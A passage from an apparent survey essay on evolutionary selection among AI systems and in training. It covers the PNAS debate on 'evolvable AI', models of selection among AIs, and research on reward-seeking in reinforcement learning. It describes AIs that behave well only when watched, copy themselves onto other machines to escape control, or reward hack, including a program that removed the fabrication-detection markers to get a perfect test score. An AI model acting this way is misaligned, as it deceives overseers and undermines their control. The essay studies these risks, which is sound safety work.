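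Boudry and Friederich think domestic animals are a better comparison. People domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Dog breeders select ruthlessly against attacks on humans, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out, although they have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. If companies, customers and regulators want obedient, helpful AIs, selection can favour docility, and Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition need not change this.

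Hendrycks had already answered this objection. He grants that people choose which AIs to build and copy, but he thinks competition largely dictates their choice. A developer who selects for safety at the expense of performance falls behind one who does not. Hendrycks counts selecting AIs for competitiveness as natural selection, and on that view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that it may be too late to select against a bad trait once people depend on the AIs that have it.

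Hendrycks is right that having a human breeder guarantees nothing. But his answer depends on what competition rewards, and calling the process natural selection does not settle that. If buyers want reliable and obedient systems, fiercer competition selects more strongly for those traits. Commercial aviation is a competitive industry, and he reports that its death toll in the United States fell by 95 per cent in 20 years, which he credits to regulation.

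Domestication works only for traits that the breeder can detect, however, and deception may be harder to detect than a crash. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI that behaved well only under observation would pass its tests in the same way, and breeders who relied on those tests would be selecting for AIs that hide bad behaviour.

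### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Cheats and parasites have emerged even in very simple digital ecosystems such as Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time with no human choosing among them.

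Müller and his co-authors do not claim that AIs already evolve in this way, but they find the comparison with livestock not very reassuring. Farmers have bred animals and crops mostly for traits that do not affect the farmer's control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may well affect developers' control. Any imperfect control also selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

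The release describes deliberate redesign as a further danger, because AIs could improve without waiting for useful mutations. Boudry and Friederich had seen it as a reason to think AI evolution is less Darwinian. The two views are compatible, because redesign by people who want safe systems can limit selection, while redesign by the AIs themselves might remove that limit and speed up the change.

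Müller and his co-authors propose that regulators restrict the replication of AIs, handle variants of models as they would genetic material, and change the pressures on AI systems so that deception gives them no advantage. The press release says that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete".

Boudry shares their fear of uncontrolled evolution but thinks it is much further off than they suggest. He argued this at length on his own site and more briefly in a letter to PNAS published in July. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding programs rewrite themselves into new versions. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce, so Boudry classes it as breeding. Müller and his co-authors had also objected that anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer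 has published it. Boudry replies that this only means there are many breeders instead of one, as with medieval crops and dogs, and that breeders with different tastes are unlikely to all produce the same selfish type.

He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because skill at chess gives a program no influence over the people who decide its future, whereas skill at persuasion might give it some.

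Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. But if animals are domestic because people control their reproduction, an AI that can copy itself onto other people's machines has the means to stop being domestic. They argue that governments should act before the evidence is complete because so much is at stake.

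In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this appeal to precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also says that breeders successfully selected animals for millennia by outward behaviour alone. He denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense, because deceiving people does not affect how a model propagates after release.

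That last claim is too strong. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because of its effect on users, and a model that deceived users into overrating it could gain in the same way. A model that hides a fault from its testers may also be released, while one that reveals the fault is retrained. Boudry is more convincing when he says that developers retrain models they catch deceiving, which makes deception a disadvantage whenever it fails.

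If AIs did start reproducing in the wild, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides of the debate agree on the most important safeguard. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot apply such controls until they can measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need them. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety reviews, which would examine a model's abilities and the whole system around it.

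## Mathematical models of selection among AIs and in training

Harris begins with the variance theorem, which requires exact copying, and then lets offspring mutate. Mutation makes the transmission term of the Price equation nonzero, and usually negative because most mutations lower fitness. Mean fitness stops rising once the loss from mutation equals the gain from selection, which can happen while mean fitness is still well below that of the best type.

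Mutation can also decide which type wins. Picture fitness as a bell-shaped hill of height $f_{\max}$ and width $s$, standing over a space of genotypes with $d$ dimensions. Mutations scatter offspring around their parents by a typical distance $\sigma$ in each direction. A population that has settled on the hill multiplies each generation by

$$\lambda = \frac{f_{\max}}{(1+k)^{d/2}}, \qquad k = \frac{\nu+\sqrt{\nu(\nu+4)}}{2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

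Here $k$ compares the squared spread of the settled population with the squared width of the hill. When mutations scatter the offspring more widely, $k$ is larger and the population multiplies more slowly.

In two dimensions, a hill of height 1 that is as wide as a typical mutation ($\nu = 1$) gives a factor of about 0.38. A hill half as high but ten times as wide as a typical mutation ($\nu = 0.01$) gives about 0.45. Only the ratio of the two factors matters, because outside conditions set the total population size. The population on the lower hill therefore grows by about 18 per cent per generation relative to the population on the taller one, whose offspring mutations more often move off the hill. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest" and cites experiments on viruses that confirm it.

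### AIs that design their successors

Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI that designs its successor may produce something very different from itself. Harris therefore replaces the hills of a fitness landscape with an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might propose, each with a fixed probability. Humans cannot choose which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power those successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness.

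In this model, mean fitness can keep falling, all the way to zero, if every program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is a little less fit than the last. Only one type is alive at a time, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection contributes nothing to the decline, which comes entirely from the transmission term.

A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. A line that starts with a step down can never get above 1, even if every later program designs a fitter successor, while a line that always steps up approaches 2. Every line that has ever stepped down eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

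Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable value, $f^*$, if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fixed share $\eta$ of every program's successors are "locked" copies. A locked copy is as fit as the original and only copies itself.

Suppose $\eta$ is one tenth and $f^*$ is 2. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. A tenth of the successors of unlocked programs above 1.9 become locked, so each of these programs adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest of the population. The rest therefore grows more slowly than these locked copies, whose share approaches 100 per cent. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so mean fitness converges to 2.

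The locked copies restore the exact inheritance that the variance theorem needs, at least for part of each generation. Developers could arrange something similar by keeping old models and running them again. But an old model keeps its fitness only if its tasks and rivals stay the same. In Harris's model, a program's fitness never depends on which other programs are running, so the model doesn't cover the population of cooperators and defectors, whose mean fitness fell although every individual copied itself exactly. Harris acknowledges that he leaves out strategic interaction between lineages.

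### Deception and the choice of test

Harris next splits fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving human evaluators:

$$f = f_C + f_D .$$

Under the same two conditions, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values. The total can reach its maximum only if both parts reach theirs.

This result also assumes that capability and deception contribute additively to fitness and that successors inherit them independently, so that a program's skill at deception does not affect how capable its successors are. Any level of capability can then occur with any level of deception. The conclusion changes if the two compete for the same resources. Suppose an AI can devote each unit of computing power either to its work, which adds 1 unit of fitness, or to deception, which adds 0.5. Selection then favours AIs that do not deceive at all.

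To reduce the danger, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He concedes that AIs might still reward hack, scoring well in ways the designers did not intend, but he expects less selection for deceiving people.

The concession removes much of the benefit. If $f_D$ stands for anything that raises a test score without raising capability, the proof still holds, and selection maximises cheating on the test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes such a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding programs that rewrite themselves. On a test with no human judge, one program got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect fabricated tool use. Automated tests help most where cheating is hard, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof, but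 few of the qualities people want from an AI are that hard to fake.

### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management also calculate how much faster AIs might adapt if they directed their own evolution. In their main example, a lineage at first grows fastest if 40 per cent of its members take a certain action, but then the environment changes and the best share becomes 60 per cent. Only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best share.

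Under Darwinian evolution, that lineage has to spread, and the population needs about 145 generations to recover 99 per cent of the growth it loses by behaving wrongly. If the other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of its remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement, the time falls to 22 generations. If its members first try out a variant of themselves that closes up to half of the gap, the time falls to 6.2 generations, or 3.9 with ten variants to choose from. Learning and search work through the Price equation's transmission term, so their effect does not depend on a rare type spreading.

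The speed helps only if the evaluator that compares the variants has the right target. With a wrong target, the lineage converges on the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but this can take very long. If the evaluator's target is 55 per cent instead of 60, Lo and Zhao's formulas give the better lineage an advantage of only about 0.5 per cent per generation. That lineage would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

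The "right" behaviour in this model is whatever makes the lineage multiply fastest. Selection therefore corrects an evaluator's mistakes in people's favour only if the AIs that serve people best also multiply fastest.

### Helping humans as insurance

A second paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), examines when that might be so. It considers lineages of AIs whose copies share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure, so all the copies can fail together. A copy can use all its resources for replication or give up a fraction $c$ of them to help humans. In ordinary times, helping only slows a lineage's replication. After a shared failure, however, helping benefits the lineage if humans prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

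Let $f$ be the share of a lineage's copies that help. In each generation a shared failure occurs with probability $p$. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they target their support. Human restoration is worth $h_H$ offspring per restored copy, and the lineage can restore $h_A$ per copy by itself. In a normal generation a self-directed copy leaves $m$ offspring. The lineage's average growth rate is then

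$$I(f) = p\log\big[h_A + (1-s)h_H + f(2s-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1-cf)\big].$$

Helping raises the first term and lowers the second. The logarithms are there because growth compounds over generations, so one disaster can undo many good years. A lineage that cannot restore itself and never helps anyone dies out at the first failure if humans restore only helpful copies. The share that maximises growth is

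$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one.

If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of a copy's resources, selection favours the following shares of helpful copies:

| | Humans restore only helpful copies ($s = 1$) | Humans are right 90% of the time ($s = 0.9$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs cannot restore themselves | 20% | 7.8% |
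| AIs have a tenth of humans' capacity to restore them | 10.2% | 0% |

Helping disappears altogether beyond either of two thresholds. Humans must target their support more accurately than

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p},$$

which is about 86 per cent in this example, even if the AIs cannot restore themselves. The AIs' own capacity relative to that of humans, $h_A/h_H$, must also stay below

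$$h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c} - (1-s),$$

which is about 20 per cent even if humans never make a mistake.

People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary times. If $2s-1$ times the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human support in place of relatedness. Selection can therefore favour helping humans even though, as Hendrycks points out, AIs and humans are unrelated, so long as AIs need something that humans can give selectively.

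The formula makes the especially doubtful assumption that copies of a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies of one model may well behave alike. If they all made the same choice in each generation, the threshold for self-restoration in the example would drop from 20 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Every copy would help below the threshold, and none would help above it.

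### How much help humans need

Selection may favour some helping and still too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful copy raises the growth rate of the human population in proportion to $\beta_+$, that each self-directed copy lowers it in proportion to $\beta_-$, and that both effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no ceiling on these effects, the human population survives only if the share of helpful copies is above

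$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If a helpful copy does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, at least half of the copies must be helpful for the good to offset the harm, far more than the 20 per cent that selection favours in the best case in the table. If a helpful copy does nine times as much good, 10 per cent is enough. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

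In this model, humans die out only if AIs can, without human help, multiply faster than people do. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to failures, their numbers fall, and people recover.

The help may also fade. As AIs multiply, the same human effort has to restore more copies, so each copy gets less and has less reason to help. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve support, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans. That process is too slow to be the main concern when one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Companies and governments could neglect this checking much sooner.

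Direct control is an alternative for as long as humans decide which AIs may replicate. Suppose that helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and that evaluators judge one AI in ten wrongly. Helpful AIs then grow fastest only if the penalty for being judged self-directed removes between 12 and 56 per cent of an AI's offspring. A lighter penalty does not offset the growth lost by helping, while a heavier one harms misjudged helpful AIs so much that pretenders, which always pass evaluation, overtake the helpful group. Deceptive AIs can lose here because deception slows their growth, unlike in Harris's model, but harsher punishment does not guarantee that they will.

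### Training as a form of selection

So far the individuals have been whole AI systems that people copy or discard. Training a single system can also resemble selection. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in whichever direction most improves its score. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes in one form:

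$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

In evolution, $\theta$ is a list of average traits, and in training it is the list of parameters. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of fitness, or of the score, with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far a given force moves them. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that do not come directly from the force, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise.

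Frank derives this form from the Price equation. For a single trait, the selection term equals the slope of relative fitness on the trait times the trait's variance. If relative fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of a trait whose variance is 4, selection raises the trait's average by 0.4. With many traits, the slopes make up $\mathbf{f}$ and the variances and covariances make up $\mathbf{M}$. The transmission term becomes $\mathbf{b}$, and Frank adds the noise separately.

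He reaches gradient descent by letting the population narrow to a single set of parameters. The slopes become gradients, and in the simplest version of gradient descent, a fixed step size replaces the variances. In many training methods, the bias is momentum, which carries part of earlier adjustments into the next one.

The expected gain from the force is $\mathbf{f}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$, which cannot be negative. In evolution this is the variance in fitness that the traits predict, so it corresponds to Fisher's partial change. It has the same limitation, which is that it treats the slopes as constant. Suppose a network with a single parameter $x$ has the score $-x^2$ and starts at $x = 1$, where the slope is −2. With a step size of 1.5, the expected gain is 1.5 × (−2)² = 6, but the step carries $x$ to −2 and the score falls from −1 to −4.

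Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, and it does not specify what the score measures. In nature, individuals compete to leave descendants, which is why selfish traits can spread. Gradient descent usually adjusts one set of parameters to improve a score that people chose. If the score measures the accuracy of a network's weather forecasts, a tendency to copy itself would not improve its score. Training can still produce selfish behaviour, but only if that behaviour raises the score or accompanies something that does.

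### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) models reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The paper treats the possible answers as a population and derives the Price equation for the average level of any trait among them. A trait that the reward ignores can then spread because it tends to occur in the answers that earn reward.

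Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones are boastful. If a round of training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.2, the share of boastful answers rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent, although nobody rewarded boasting. In Fisher's terms, boasting has a positive average excess and an average effect of zero.

Real training changes parameters that all answers share, so it can also alter answers that the model never produced during training. This made it unclear whether the equation would work in practice. Soubki and colleagues tested it on language models trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question, and found that the equation's estimates closely followed the measured traits.

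Safety researchers worry especially about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. For example, a model might notice that it could rig the tests of its code and refrain only because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking but has not hacked anything, and it might behave differently if it expected no grader.

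A toy model in *Physics of RL* explores when training would favour this habit. Let $q$ be the share of a model's attempts that involve reward-seeking, and let $A$ and $B$ be the average rewards with and without it. The covariance between reward-seeking and reward is

$$q(1-q)(A-B).$$

This covariance has the form of the selection term in the Price equation, although the toy model does not start from that equation. When reward-seeking is rare, the pressure for it is weak. Meanwhile, the model being trained gets better at each task in ordinary ways, which narrows the gap between $A$ and $B$.

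Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about reward, carries over from one kind of task to another much more than ordinary skills do. Each new kind of task then strengthens the habit everywhere but improves ordinary skill mainly on that task. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task it takes for the habit to prevail. If reward-seeking brings no extra reward to begin with, the covariance is zero and variety does not help it.

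Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is similar in aim to the Price equation and measures the training pressures behind these changes. Apollo Research and its partners checked the framework in several training set-ups. They hope such measurements will make it possible to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

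Evidence that real models become reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI earlier took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original finding.
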